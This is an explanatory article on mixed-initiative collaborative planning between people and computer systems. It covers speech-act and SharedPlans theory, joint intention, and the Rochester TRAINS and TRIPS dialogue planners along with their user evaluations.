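# Mixed-initiative collaborative planning between people and AI agents

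## What planning together by dialogue involves

In mixed-initiative collaborative planning, a person and a computer system build a plan together. Either can propose a step, and the other can accept, reject or revise it. Its ideas come largely from research in the 1970s and 1980s on how people work out each other's purposes in conversation. Researchers later built spoken systems of this kind for routing trains, evacuating an island and checking on patients at home. Developers have since taken up a similar arrangement, usually called co-planning, for language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks on a computer.

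This invented example shows the parts of planning by dialogue. A relief coordinator has to get medicine to a clinic before dark and tells the system to send the van over the river bridge. The system replies that the bridge is closed to vehicles of that weight and suggests the north road, which takes twenty minutes longer. The coordinator says, "All right."

The objective here is a state of affairs, the medicine being at the clinic. Driving the van along a particular road is a step towards it, and nightfall and the weight limit are constraints on which steps are acceptable. Each remark is also a communicative act, something the speaker does by saying it. The coordinator makes a proposal, the system rejects it and makes another, and she accepts. Her "all right" changes the north road from a candidate into part of a plan that both sides can build on.

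Ferguson and Allen (2006), in *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving*, define initiative as the ability to direct what a group does. In a mixed-initiative system, each participant contributes what it can, and the lead passes to whoever can solve the current problem. A telephone menu is not mixed-initiative, because it controls the caller from start to finish. A system can briefly take the lead in the conversation, for example by asking "which van?", or take the lead in the task, for example by proposing the north road. Allen, Ferguson and Stent (2001), in *An Architecture For More Realistic Conversational Systems*, acknowledge that their planning system, TRIPS, could interrupt to clarify or correct something but could not change who led the task. The component that interpreted the user's words also drove the system's behavior, which left little room for the system to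 have its own goals.

Pegram, St. Amant and Riedl (1999), in *An approach to visual interaction in mixed-initiative planning*, cite James Allen's earlier description, in which the initiative moves flexibly as opportunities arise, the focus of attention shifts to suit the user, and the parties maintain shared knowledge that they don't have to state. Pegram and colleagues add that users who delegate tasks should still be able to guide and review decisions.

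### Why a finished plan is not enough

A planner is a program that finds or checks a sequence of actions for achieving given objectives under given constraints. Perrault and Allen's *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* describes the classical design, in which the program has a set of operators. Each operator stands for a kind of action and lists its preconditions (what must hold beforehand) and its effects. Given descriptions of the present state and the goal, the planner returns a sequence of operators that leads from one to the other.

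To use such a program, the relief coordinator would have to state at the start the deadline, the load, the vehicles she can spare and whatever she thinks about the roads. But users typically give only partial descriptions of what they want done, as Ferguson and Allen observed, and the system has to match these fragments against its own knowledge of tasks to determine how it can help.

Transcripts of people planning together are even messier. Allen and colleagues quote from a collection of conversations about emergency management in Monroe County, New York. One speaker wonders how to divide the work and suggests three helicopter trips. The other never takes up the suggestion and proposes sending an ambulance to the marketplace. Each speaker offers part of a solution without stating a complete problem that a planner could take as input.

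Plans also change once people start to carry them out. After a decade of building collaborative planners, Ferguson and Allen wrote that it is very difficult even to construct a realistic plan with a user unless the system can also reason about executing and repairing it. Grosz and Kraus (1996) argued in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* that because several parties modify a partial plan as they go, engineers have to build in the capacity for collaboration from the start.

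A planning partner has to work out how a remark should change the plan. It also has to distinguish what both sides have agreed on from what only one side has suggested.

### Utterances as steps in a speaker's plan

Intention recognition means working out why a speaker said something, and so which change they want. Early planning systems drew on an account of it that goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that someone who says "I do" at a wedding is performing an act, not describing one. In 1979 Cohen and Perrault applied this idea to automated planning by treating speech acts as operators. Like other actions, speech acts have preconditions and effects, but their effects are mainly on what the speaker and hearer believe about each other. In principle, a program can then plan a request by the same method it uses to plan a drive across town.

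In James Allen and Raymond Perrault's 1980 account, a hearer infers the speaker's goal and plan from a single utterance and knowledge of the plans she might have. *Plans for Discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1988) summarizes the next step: a cooperative hearer supplies any information the speaker needs that is missing from the plan.

Perrault and Allen set out the rules of inference in a companion article. Under one rule, a hearer who believes that the speaker wants to do an action can plausibly infer that she wants its effects. A more complex rule applies the same inference to what the speaker means to communicate. If she wants the hearer to recognize her intention to do the action, she plausibly also wants him to recognize her intention to achieve its effects.

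Their example "Can you tell me the secret?" shows why they needed both. Literally, it is a yes-or-no question. The hearer may infer that the speaker would like to know the secret, and tell her out of helpfulness. Or he may see that she meant him to draw this inference and act on it, in which case she has requested the secret. The words alone do not determine what a speaker means, since a parent leaving a child at a station may ask "Do you know when the train leaves?" and want a yes or a no. Because the rules give only plausible conclusions, a set of heuristics rates the candidates.

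A program used this process to play an information clerk at a railway station. It took in simple English sentences and returned the speech acts it recognized, and it could handle every example in the article. Perrault and Allen chose the station because exchanges there are short and passengers have few goals. The setting is also easier than joint planning, because the passenger arrives with a plan and the clerk only fills a gap in it.

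*Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* (Traum and Allen, 1994) later added obligation to the beliefs, goals and intentions that a dialogue system tracks. Obligation naturally explains the link between a question and its answer. A system may have good reason to skip a question, such as needing to report an accident, but it still owes the user a response. Allen and colleagues noted that an apology may be enough.

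### SharedPlans

Grosz and Sidner thought this line of work rested on a mistaken assumption, which they called the master-slave assumption, that one party forms the plan and the other works out what it is and helps execute it. This may be adequate for a single question and answer, but in a longer conversation two people may develop a plan that neither had at the beginning.

In one illustration, two children, one with blue blocks and one with green, decide to build a tower together. No combination of private plans describes what they are doing, because the child with the blue blocks is not planning a blue tower with gaps where the other child's green blocks will fit.

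Grosz and Sidner called a plan that two parties hold together a SharedPlan. It rests on mutual belief, which means that each party believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. For example, two children building a block tower have a SharedPlan when they mutually believe that each can place her own blocks, that doing so will produce the tower, and that each intends to do her part as a contribution to it. They must also have those intentions.

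A default rule describes how a SharedPlan gets started. If one party wants something, both are cooperative and they are talking about it, both may assume that she would like a SharedPlan for getting it. The rule covers only her wish, so the other party must still assent, openly or by implication, before the two even count as working towards a SharedPlan. In the relief case, the coordinator assents to the system's proposal by saying "all right".

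Grosz and Kraus later found gaps in this first version. It assumed that every joint action splits directly into actions by single people, it did not account for a commitment to a partner's success, and it had little to offer on people who do not yet know how to do what they have agreed to do. Their revised conditions use the word recipe for a set of smaller actions and constraints that together amount to doing the larger action. A group has a collaborative plan for an action when:

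1. its members mutually believe in a recipe for the action, which may still be partial;
2. each member intends that the action be done, and that the others succeed in their parts of it;
3. individuals or subgroups have plans of their own for the smaller actions.

Any of these may be incomplete during planning. In Grosz and Kraus's running example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Neither needs to know the details of the other's dish, but they cannot both use the same pan at once, so each has to watch for conflicts and raise them. Both need to know the details of the plan for the dessert.

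The theory distinguishes two attitudes that people conflate in everyday speech. Kate intends *to* make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how and eventually making it. She intends *that* Dan be able to make the lasagna, which rules out intentions that conflict with his success and can lead her to help him or keep him informed, but does not commit her to planning his cooking.

A plan of this kind can also become less complete. If the north road flooded, the coordinator and the system would still share their objective but would have to find another recipe for it. Grosz and Kraus offered their logic as a specification for agent designers and did not expect anyone to run it directly. They conceded that one requirement, that an agent believe it can succeed at whatever it intends, was too strong.

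### Joint intention and the duty to tell one's partner

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) explains joint action in terms of commitment. Drivers who decide to travel as a convoy are a team, while drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they act at the same time and coordinate by following signs and rules.

Two agents can each intend to do their part in a plan, and know that the other does too, yet still fail to act together. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) give the example of a convoy in which one driver leads another until the follower knows his way home. If the leader realizes that he has no idea where the follower lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. The convoy can also fail when both drivers are considerate. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may assume that the follower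 now knows the way and drive on. Levesque and colleagues aimed this criticism at theories including the first version of SharedPlans.

Levesque and colleagues start by defining one person's commitment to a goal. She is committed if she believes that the goal does not yet hold, wants it to hold at some point, and keeps wanting this until she believes that it holds or never will. She may also drop the goal if her reason for it lapses. This definition does not work for a team, because members may learn at different times that the goal holds or never will. Levesque and colleagues therefore define a weak goal, which someone has if she either still wants the goal to hold, or believes that it holds or never will and wants both partners to know this.

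Two people have a joint commitment when they mutually believe that the goal has not yet been achieved and that they both want it. They must also continue to mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that the goal has been achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer applies.

The duty to tell one's partner follows from the definition. When a partner privately discovers that the goal is out of reach, she stops pursuing it and the joint commitment lapses, but she is then individually committed to making the fact known to both. A system that learned of a flood on the north road could not drop the van trip without telling its partner. Levesque and colleagues similarly explain small signals such as "OK", "uh-huh" and "ready" as attempts to establish and maintain mutual belief.

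The theory requires someone to keep working at a goal even while she suspects that her partner has given it up. The defense is that joint efforts would fall apart if everyone quit at the first doubt, and that she can rely on her partner to speak up if the work is futile. But the theory assumes that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually, which isn't guaranteed when a system mishears its user. Such a commitment is also hard to reconcile with a person's right to veto the plan at any moment. The later version of SharedPlans bases a similar duty to speak up on the intention that one's partner succeed, which is a reason to keep the partner informed.

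### How a proposal becomes a commitment

*Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Ferguson and Allen, 2005) applies these theories to an office assistant whose user says she wants to purchase an LCD projector for her class. She may be reporting a wish, in which case "OK" would be an adequate reply. She may be mentioning something she plans to do herself, in which case "Good luck with that" would be appropriate. Or she may be proposing that she and the system take on the purchase as a joint goal. The system uses this collaborative interpretation whenever it can, because it is an assistant.

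Once the system understands the proposal, a separate component, the Task Manager, decides whether to commit to it. If the user had already asked for a projector that morning, for example, the system might do well to check whether she wants a second one or has forgotten the first request.

Suppose the Task Manager adopts the goal and needs an agreed budget. The system first looks for a figure that both sides have already agreed on. If there isn't one, it reports a figure it has committed to, proposes one it prefers, or checks one it believes the user prefers. If it has none of these, it asks the user. The user's answer, "Fifteen hundred dollars", counts as a proposal, which means that the user wants this budget and will commit to it if the system does too. Once the Task Manager agrees, the system says "OK" and the budget becomes a joint commitment.

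Ferguson and Allen drew only loosely on the theories. They wrote in 2006 that they followed the joint-intention view "at least in spirit", and their implementation did not use a full theorem prover for the logic of belief and intention.

### Three layers

Little in the budget exchange is specific to projectors, and the same procedure could settle a departure time. Some of the knowledge a planning partner needs is domain-independent, meaning that it stays the same when the subject changes. It includes how to take turns, recognize a proposal, and tell when a reply is owed. Other knowledge is task-specific, tied to a kind of activity such as planning or interviewing. Ferguson and Allen point out that when two parties are planning, either may add an action to satisfy an open precondition or a constraint to resolve a conflict. When a user is teaching the system a new task, the system should expect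 her to show or describe the next step. Domain-specific knowledge covers the subject itself, such as trucks and roads, or medicines and doses.

Understanding a single remark can require knowledge of conversation, planning, and the domain. Allen and colleagues give the example "The bridge over the Genesee is blocked". A system needs only general knowledge of conversation to recognize that the remark calls for a response. With knowledge of planning, it can identify two possible meanings. The speaker may be pointing out a problem with the current plan or introducing a new objective, to reopen the bridge. To choose between them, the system needs to know whether any existing plan uses the bridge and whether reopening a bridge is a reasonable goal for these users.

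Allen and colleagues had designed TRIPS to separate conversation from reasoning about the task, but knowledge of particular tasks and domains ended up in the component that managed the dialogue. This made it harder to move the system to a new domain and to tell which parts of its behavior were general. In the redesign, the general components handle only abstract objectives, solutions, resources and situations. One party initiates a change to one of these objects and the other completes the change by accepting it, a pattern that later work develops into collaborative problem-solving acts. The Task Manager translates the abstract changes into work for particular programs, which in one planning domain were a planner, a route finder, a scheduler and a database of facts about time.

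## TRAINS: planning train routes by speech and keyboard

James Allen's group at the University of Rochester built its first collaborative planning programs in the TRAINS project, which produced a prototype every year from 1990 to 1993. The programs helped a person plan shipments on a simulated railroad. The group also recorded pairs of people working on such problems to study how they talked them through. The University of Rochester's *The TRAINS Project* lists these recordings among the project's early achievements.

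### Recording people as they planned

In each recording, one person played the user, who had a shipping problem to solve, and another played the system, a planning assistant. The University of Rochester's *Details on Annotated TRAINS dialogs* (1997) gives two of the problems. One was to get a boxcar of oranges to Bath by 8 a.m. The other was to get a tanker of orange juice to Avon and a boxcar of bananas to Corning, both by 3 p.m. Every problem started at midnight. Both people had a map, but the assistant's was more detailed.

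The TRAINS-93 collection contains 98 dialogues, with 34 speakers, 20 tasks and six and a half hours of speech (Allen and Heeman 1995, *TRAINS Spoken Dialog Corpus*). The group wanted the setting to resemble a conversation with a computer, but according to *Identifying Discourse Markers in Spoken Dialog*, the user knew that the assistant was a person. Because the recordings show people talking to a partner who understands them, they provide little evidence of how people cope with a machine that doesn't. In the University of Rochester's *TRAINS spoken dialogue transcriptions*, the longest conversation lasts just over 13 minutes, on a problem that another pair solved in 2 minutes 39 seconds.

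*Integrating Natural Language Understanding and Plan Reasoning in the TRAINS-93 Conversation System*, by Traum, Allen and colleagues, includes a lightly edited dialogue from the earlier TRAINS-91 recordings. The user opens with the objective, "We better ship a boxcar of oranges to Bath by 8 AM," and the assistant says "Okay." The user then says they need a boxcar at Corning, where there are oranges, and an engine to move it. The user proposes that an engine at Avon pick up the boxcar at Dansville, load the oranges at Corning and go on to Bath. The assistant agrees to each piece before the user adds the next. At the end the user asks "How does that sound?" and the assistant approves the whole plan.

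A remark such as "There are oranges at Corning" might inform the assistant, check a fact, ask a question or suggest using those oranges. The TRAINS-93 program, which could handle this dialogue, listed the possible readings and looked for one that fitted the plan so far. If it could not connect a suggested action to the plan, or could connect it in several ways, it had reason to ask for clarification. If the action fitted but was a poor choice, the program could reject it and make a counterproposal. It also filled in details the user had left out, and had to suggest any important ones to the user so that both were still working from the same plan.

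People spent much of their time on things other than adding steps. Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996), in *TRAINS-95*, informally sorted the utterances in one hour of the recordings:

| What the speaker was doing | Share of utterances |
|---|---|
| Evaluating or comparing options | 25% |
| Suggesting courses of action | 23% |
| Establishing the state of the world | 13% |
| Clarifying or confirming what someone said | 13% |
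| Discussing how to go about the problem | 10% |
| Summarizing courses of action | 10% |
| Identifying problems or alternatives | 7% |

### From speech to a route

The group wanted people to be able to use TRAINS-95 with almost no training, so they simplified the problem. They removed the freight, and the user only had to move engines to certain cities on a map of the eastern United States and Canada. Bad weather or track work could delay traffic through some of the cities.

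The speech recognizer came from Carnegie Mellon University and had been trained on airline reservations, so its vocabulary included words irrelevant to planning train routes, such as "Riyadh" and "DC3". Ferguson and colleagues chose not to build a better one because they wanted to test whether the rest of the system could still work with an off-the-shelf recognizer. Its word error rate on TRAINS-95 conversations was about 30%.

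A second program tried to undo the recognizer's typical mistakes. Given the recognized words *o*, it searched for the sequence of words *s* that maximizes

Prob(*o* | *s*) × Prob(*s*)

Here Prob(*s*) is the probability that a user would say *s*, and Prob(*o* | *s*) is the probability that the recognizer would produce *o* if the user said *s*. The researchers estimated both from transcripts of earlier sessions. When a user said "Go via Syracuse and Buffalo", the recognizer produced "go B X Syracuse at Buffalo", and the correction program changed this to "go via Syracuse via Buffalo".

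The parser then looked for the shortest series of communicative acts that accounted for the words. It did not need a complete sentence, and it could skip words that made no sense. Typed sentences and mouse clicks went through the same parser.

Next, the system matched phrases such as "the train" to objects on the map. The verbal reasoner then worked out what each act meant at that point in the conversation. If the user wanted to extend or change the plan, the verbal reasoner passed the request to a problem solver, which turned it into queries for the domain reasoner, the component that used the map to find routes. When the user added a constraint, the domain reasoner followed the principle of minimal change, preferring a new route that altered the existing plan as little as possible.

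The system's overall structure came from the plan-based theories of the previous two decades. But general methods of intention recognition were too slow for live conversation, so the developers wrote rules specific to train routes. They also designed the system to usually pick one interpretation of an ambiguous remark and act on it, since the user could correct a wrong guess.

### A misheard correction

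In one session the user began, "Okay. Let's take a train from Detroit to Washington." Even after correction, the system's transcript was "okay let's send contain from Detroit to Washington". The parser divided this into an acknowledgment, a statement it could not interpret and a fragment that mentioned a route. The acknowledgment had no effect because there was nothing yet to acknowledge, and the system ignored the statement. It checked that there was an engine at Detroit and took the fragment as a new goal. The route planner could not find routes of more than four hops between cities, so the system asked the user which way to go.

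The user chose Toledo and Pittsburgh. The system drew a route on the map and warned that high winds at Scranton and Baltimore would add five hours. The user answered, "No. Let's take the train from Detroit to Washington via Cincinnati."

The recognizer turned "no" into "now" and missed "Cincinnati". The remaining words looked as if the user was accepting the first route and asking to extend it. But under the plan the engine had already left Detroit, so this could not be an extension, and there was no other engine in Detroit that the user could have meant. The problem solver therefore interpreted the request as a correction to the route. The request contained no new constraint, but the system had just mentioned two delays, so the problem solver guessed that the user wanted to avoid those cities and planned a route around them.

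The user accepted the new route, although they had not asked for it, and gave up on Cincinnati. The system had understood the purpose of the remark but not its content.

### Speech compared with typing

By the time Ferguson and colleagues described TRAINS-95 in 1996, more than 100 people had used it at conferences and workshops and in experiments. Sikorski and Allen (1996), in *A task-based evaluation of the TRAINS-95 dialogue system*, judged it by how long people took to reach a solution and by the quality of the final plan, measured as the time the trains would need to travel the planned routes.

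Sixteen undergraduates from computer science courses, none of whom had used the system before, took part. They watched a tutorial of about two and a half minutes, practiced briefly and then worked through the same five tasks in the same order. Each task required them to move three trains to three cities, and one of the routes was always too long for the route planner to find without help. Participants alternated between speech and keyboard for the first four tasks, half starting with speech and half with keyboard, and chose for themselves on the fifth.

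The sixteen participants completed 73 of the 80 tasks. Spoken and typed sessions produced plans of similar quality, but planning by speech took only 68% as long as planning by keyboard. Twelve participants chose speech for the last task. Three of the other four had done at least as well by typing.

All seven failures happened in spoken sessions. The design implies 44 spoken sessions and 36 typed ones, so about one spoken session in six failed. In three of the failures, the participant misunderstood what the system had done and stopped, believing the trains were where they should be. In the other four, the system proposed an inefficient route and misheard the participant's rejection as acceptance. It then treated each attempt to improve the route as an extension of it, until the route ran past its destination.

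The second pattern follows from how TRAINS-95 decided that a user had accepted a step. After proposing a route, it moved on to another goal unless it recognized the user's next remark as a rejection. It could therefore treat a route as accepted because it had failed to recognize the user's objection.

The researchers switched between speech and typing to vary the number of recognition errors, and did not present the experiment as a general comparison of the two. They concluded that speech was workable in this task despite the errors, but acknowledged that rules written for one small domain might explain much of the success. Nobody in the experiment planned without the system or with a stronger route planner, so the results don't show whether planning jointly was better than those alternatives.

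In *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation*, Stent and Allen (1997) report average times of 371, 298, 203, 174 and 274 seconds for the five TRAINS-95 tasks. They interpret these times as a slight learning curve. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

### The trouble with changing a route

TRAINS-96 added realistic distances and travel times and was meant to make routes easier to modify. Stent and Allen tested it in November 1996 with sixteen new participants on the same five tasks, treating each person's first session as practice. Of the remaining 64 sessions, 17 ended without the goals being met, not counting those in which the system crashed.

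In seven of the 17, the participant had reached all the goals and then lost at least one while trying to change a route. One person had a complete plan after two minutes and spent almost seven more trying to modify it. Recognition errors and participants' clipped commands caused some of this trouble, but Stent and Allen mostly blamed the components that managed the dialogue and the plan. Participants would try five or six wordings, and the system would reject them all, partly because of a programming error that the group later fixed. One participant suggested that the system ask whether to lock a finished route, so that it could not change the route again without permission.

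The experiment was also meant to test an extra program that pieced together sentence fragments, and a display of the words the system had recognized. Neither had a statistically significant effect. Stent and Allen thought a proper test would need at least 100 people.

Stent and Allen also set a harder task, which they used only to collect data. Participants had to send as many of seven trains as possible to Scranton, without using any stretch of track twice and with no route longer than 25 hours. Only two people satisfied every constraint. Very few asked how long the routes would take. Stent and Allen attributed the two successes to luck, because these two participants could not have known that their plans met the limits.

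### Why the planner played so small a part

The 2023 survey *Towards a Neural Era in Dialogue Management for Collaboration* traces plan-based dialogue systems to AI planning and names TRAINS as a notable example. But Ferguson and colleagues reported that traditional planning technology had no major role in TRAINS-95, and they had difficulty seeing how a conventional planner could fit into a mixed-initiative system.

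Ferguson and colleagues argued that a planning partner usually lacks the full description of the situation and the goal that a traditional planner takes as input. Which facts matter becomes clear only as the plan develops, and people's preferences change as well. People may also reject a plan without saying why. The recordings seemed to support this view, since only 23% of the utterances in the hour they analyzed added or refined steps.

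Ferguson and colleagues proposed a different cycle, which they called "look then leap". The person and the system pick a goal and collect some constraints on it. The system then produces a complete solution as soon as it can, and the two criticize, correct or accept it. They thought that collaborators do better with a definite plan to criticize, whereas many planning systems of the time put off each choice for as long as possible.

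In a sample TRAINS dialogue, the user sends a train from Chicago to Detroit. The system draws a route through Toledo and immediately reports that bad weather there will add five hours. It has no information about whether the delay matters to the user, who says "That's ok" and moves on to the next train. A planner built to minimize travel time would have avoided Toledo, even though this user did not mind the delay.

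TRAINS-95 itself is weaker evidence for Ferguson and colleagues' case, because the planner's small role in it was partly their own decision. They acknowledged that a perfect route planner would have been easy to build for this map. They deliberately limited the one they had, and made it choose at random among the routes it found, so that people would have to interact with it.

The 23% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures only what people talked about, and a partner may have to do a lot of planning before it can say that one option is five hours slower than another. People compared options in a quarter of the utterances, and Ferguson and colleagues expected that share to grow when a computer joined the conversation, because it can do more and larger analyses.

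Their argument about incomplete descriptions is stronger, but it applies mainly to the start of a conversation. Once the user has named an engine, a destination and the cities to avoid, finding a route is a well-defined problem. TRAINS-93 had already used standard planning methods to fill such gaps. The difficulty is keeping the request up to date as the user changes it, which is when the TRAINS-96 sessions broke down most often. Ferguson and colleagues thought existing methods for repairing plans offered limited help because they shared many of the same restrictions.

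Ferguson and colleagues did leave room for conventional planners as "specialists". Another layer of the system would keep track of the goals and plans under discussion, and call on a planner or scheduler whenever part of the problem was definite enough. The group took this up in its next system, TRIPS, which planned the evacuation of an island.

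## TRIPS: planning the evacuation of an island

The last TRAINS programs only had to route trains between cities. Their successor, TRIPS (The Rochester Interactive Planning System), also had to coordinate different kinds of vehicles carrying different loads, according to the University of Rochester's *A Comparison of TRAINS and TRIPS*. The Rochester group developed TRIPS on the problem of evacuating a fictional island called Pacifica.

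TRIPS acts as an assistant to a manager who has to evacuate the island of Pacifica as a hurricane approaches. The manager can use vehicles such as trucks and helicopters to get the residents to one of the island's cities, from which they would presumably leave for safety. The plan may have to stay within limits on time or cost and allow for the weather.

*The Pacifica Domain* (Ferguson and Allen, 2000) explains why the evacuation made a good research problem. Researchers can tell when the task is complete and measure how good a plan is, for example by how long it takes or how many constraints it violates. They can also make the problem harder by adding people, changing the vehicles or altering the roads. The hardest versions would be difficult for people and impossible for TRIPS alone, so they are a natural test of whether people and TRIPS do better together.

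*Human-Machine Collaborative Planning* (Allen and Ferguson, 2002) includes a picture of a session in progress. The screen has a map of the routes so far, a timeline of the plan, and charts showing where people are still waiting and when each vehicle is available. It also shows the speech recognizer's transcription of the user's last command, so the user can see whether TRIPS misheard. A similar display of recognized words had made no significant difference in the TRAINS-96 experiment.

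In Allen and Ferguson's examples, TRIPS puts a suggested change straight into the plan and shows the result. The user can then object, undo the change or carry on. As in TRAINS-95, a step becomes part of the agreed plan mainly because the user sees it and moves on.

### Four levels of a plan

TRIPS recorded a session's objectives, candidate plans and history in a problem-solving state, and kept each plan at four levels. Suppose the user wants to move the people of Abyss, a town on Pacifica, to Delta.

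1. The objectives are the goals and the constraints on them, here getting the people of Abyss to Delta as soon as possible. TRIPS can divide an objective into smaller ones.
2. The abstract plan is an outline of how to achieve the objectives. It might consist of driving a truck to Abyss, loading it, driving to Delta and unloading. It records how the steps depend on each other but leaves some choices open, so many different schedules would fit it.
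3. The straw plan is one of those schedules. TRIPS settles the open choices and gives every action a start and end time, based on how long the action should take.
4. The expected scenario describes the island before, during and after the plan. It can include outside events, such as the arrival of the storm.

The straw plan gives the user something specific to criticize, like the early solutions in the "look then leap" cycle that the group had proposed for TRAINS. Many of the maps and charts on the screen come from it. When the user objects to something in the straw plan, TRIPS usually adds a constraint to the abstract plan or the objectives and produces a new schedule. For example, if the user complained that the truck would arrive too late, TRIPS could record a deadline that later versions of the plan would have to meet.

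Much of what TRIPS contributes also appears in the straw plan. TRIPS could not take over the lead in the task, but when a user asks only for the people of Abyss to reach Delta, it chooses a vehicle, a route and a timetable. These choices stay in the plan unless the user questions them.

### What a user can do to the plan

Allen and Ferguson illustrate the main operations with an invented dialogue. They give only the user's side and ask the reader to imagine TRIPS responding to each remark with a modified plan.

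| Operation | What the user says | What TRIPS does |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce an objective | "We need to get the people from Exodus to Delta for evacuation ASAP" | Adds the objective and, if it is specific enough, plans all the way down to a schedule |
| Refine the objective | "Let's use a helicopter" | Adds this detail and works out its consequences |
| Correct the solution | "No, let's use a helicopter from Bath instead" | Replaces part of the plan |
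| Undo | "Scratch that" | Goes back to an earlier point in the session |
| Evaluate | "How long will it take" | Works out the answer from the straw plan or the expected scenario |
| Modify the objective | "Oh, let's take them to Calypso for evacuation instead" | Changes the objective and plans for it again |
| Specify a solution | "First, fly them to high pass junction" | Puts this action into the abstract plan |
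| Extend the solution | "Then use a truck to get them to Calypso" | Adds a further action to the abstract plan |
| Compare options | "What if we used some buses instead" | Sets up another whole plan beside the current one |
| Reject an option | "Forget it" | Drops one of the plans |
| Select an option | "Let's use the bus plan then" | Continues with the chosen plan |
| Cancel | "Oh, the weather's changed, forget the whole thing" | Deletes the plan and the objective behind it |

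The dialogue illustrates the design rather than what TRIPS could do. The prototype, for example, could compare options only in limited ways. In practice, the most common operations were specifying and extending solutions, so Allen and Ferguson made simple extensions fast.

The user says "instead" three times in this dialogue, once to ask for a helicopter from another town, once for another destination, and once for a whole alternative plan. Allen and Ferguson found that when users asked for a change, it was almost always unclear whether they meant to change the goal or the solution.

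When a user who has been planning with a truck says "use a helicopter instead", TRIPS has to record the helicopter as part of the objective and plan that part again. A helicopter may carry fewer people than a truck, so one truck journey might become several flights, and just replacing the word "truck" in each step could leave people behind.

Two other remarks show what can go wrong if TRIPS changes the plan at the wrong level. A user who says "Don't send the truck to Abyss" still wants to evacuate the people there, so TRIPS should look for another way to do it, whereas "Forget about the people at Abyss" cancels the goal. If TRIPS mistook the first remark for the second, it would stop planning to evacuate the people at Abyss.

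Allen and Ferguson use cases like these to argue that collaborative planning needs all four levels. When the user asks how long the evacuation will take, for example, TRIPS gets the time from the schedule or the scenario, but whether that time is good enough depends on a deadline in the objectives. The cases show that each level is useful, but they do not rule out a design with fewer levels.

### Choosing among possible meanings

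Allen and Ferguson discuss the question "Can we use a helicopter to get the people from Abyss". The user may be asking whether a helicopter could do this or suggesting that they use one. In either case, the helicopter might serve a new goal, extend an existing solution or replace part of one, so there are six possible readings.

The existing plan helps to distinguish between these interpretations. If nobody has mentioned the people of Abyss, the user is probably introducing a new goal. If a truck has just brought people from Calypso to Abyss on their way to Delta, a helicopter flight would complete their journey. If a truck is already due to take people from Abyss to Delta, the user is probably thinking of flying them instead.

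To choose how to interpret a remark, TRIPS first looked at its wording. "Instead" suggests a change to the plan, while "I want to" makes a new goal more likely. It also discarded readings that would not make sense, such as adding a goal the plan already includes or deleting an action it doesn't contain. If the wording did not settle the matter, TRIPS first tried to read the remark as extending the current solution, then as changing it, and finally as introducing a new goal. This order came from earlier work by Litman and Allen. Allen and Ferguson treated it as a stopgap until they had a fuller model of how people solve problems.

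Suppose again that a truck is due to take people from Abyss to Delta. Moving these people is already an objective, and the plan already covers their whole journey, so TRIPS can rule out a new goal or an extension, which leaves a change of vehicle. Changing only the name of the town in the question would change its most likely meaning. Asking about people at Barnacle, which the plan does not yet cover, would introduce a new goal. Asking about people from Delta would extend the plan by flying the evacuees onward once they arrived.

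TRIPS must also decide whether the user is asking or suggesting, because it should answer a question but change the plan in response to a suggestion. One test is to treat the user's remark as a suggestion if the change it mentions is feasible. But users may also ask about feasible changes, and a user who only wanted information might then have to remove a helicopter that TRIPS had added to the plan.

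Trying extension first risks repeating a mistake of TRAINS-95, which sometimes extended routes that users were trying to correct. TRIPS was better protected because it checked whether each interpretation made sense and let users undo a change. Still, if the recognizer missed the word "instead", TRIPS would lose one of its main clues that the user wanted a change.

TRIPS also had to work out which plan, and which part of it, the user meant. It assumed that people keep working on the same plan and objective until they signal otherwise, for example by saying "Let's go back to the helicopter plan". It used the state of the plan to resolve ambiguous references. In an example from *TRIPS* (Ferguson and Allen, 1999), a user says "Send the truck to Delta" when there are two trucks. If one is already at Delta, the user must mean the other.

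### Sending a truck somewhere else

The command "Send truck one to Abyss instead of Bath" shows how TRIPS carried out a change. TRIPS derived three things from it:

- a necessary condition, that the part of the plan to be changed has an action involving truck one and the destination Bath
- something to delete, the destination Bath
- something to add, the destination Abyss.

TRIPS then searched for a part of the plan that met the necessary condition, starting with what the user had last discussed. Without this condition, it might have redirected truck two or changed a truck one journey unrelated to Bath.

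Next, TRIPS checks whether Bath, the item to delete, is part of the objective. If the objective was to take people to Bath, the user has changed the goal, so TRIPS replaces Bath with Abyss in the objective and calls the planner to find a new solution. If the objective was to take people to Delta, and truck one was only going to Bath on the way, the goal stays the same. TRIPS then replaces every action in which truck one goes to Bath with one in which it goes to Abyss, and replans so that the rest of the plan still fits together.

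This is a simple way to tell whether a place is where people need to end up or only somewhere a vehicle passes through. It depends on TRIPS having a correct record of the objective, and its developers found that it often didn't have one.

### The hybrid planner

Allen and Ferguson started with an existing planner that used interval temporal logic, a formal language for describing what is true over stretches of time. The planner repeatedly picked a goal that the plan did not yet achieve. It then either added an action to achieve the goal or assumed that something already true would stay true long enough. For example, it might assume that a truck that reached Abyss at noon would still be there when people boarded. Finally, it resolved any conflicts. The method could represent complicated situations but was too slow for realistic problems, so Allen and Ferguson divided the work among several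 components.

The task decomposer chooses the steps, using stored knowledge of how to break down each kind of objective. For an evacuation, the steps are to get vehicles to the city, load people into them, send the vehicles to the destination and unload. If there are several ways to do something, the decomposer can compare them and look for the best.

The plan establisher is the original planner without the ability to add steps. It takes the steps from the decomposer and works out whether they fit together, in what order, and what has to stay true between them. This may still take a lot of searching. The establisher can handle actions that overlap, actions whose effects depend on circumstances, and events outside the plan.

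The temporal database stores the resulting description of the world over time. TRIPS uses it to answer questions about the state of the island at a given point in the plan.

The scheduler turns the abstract plan into a straw plan with definite times. The general scheduling problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. TRIPS therefore uses an approximation whose running time grows with the cube of the problem's size, so a problem twice as large takes about eight times as long.

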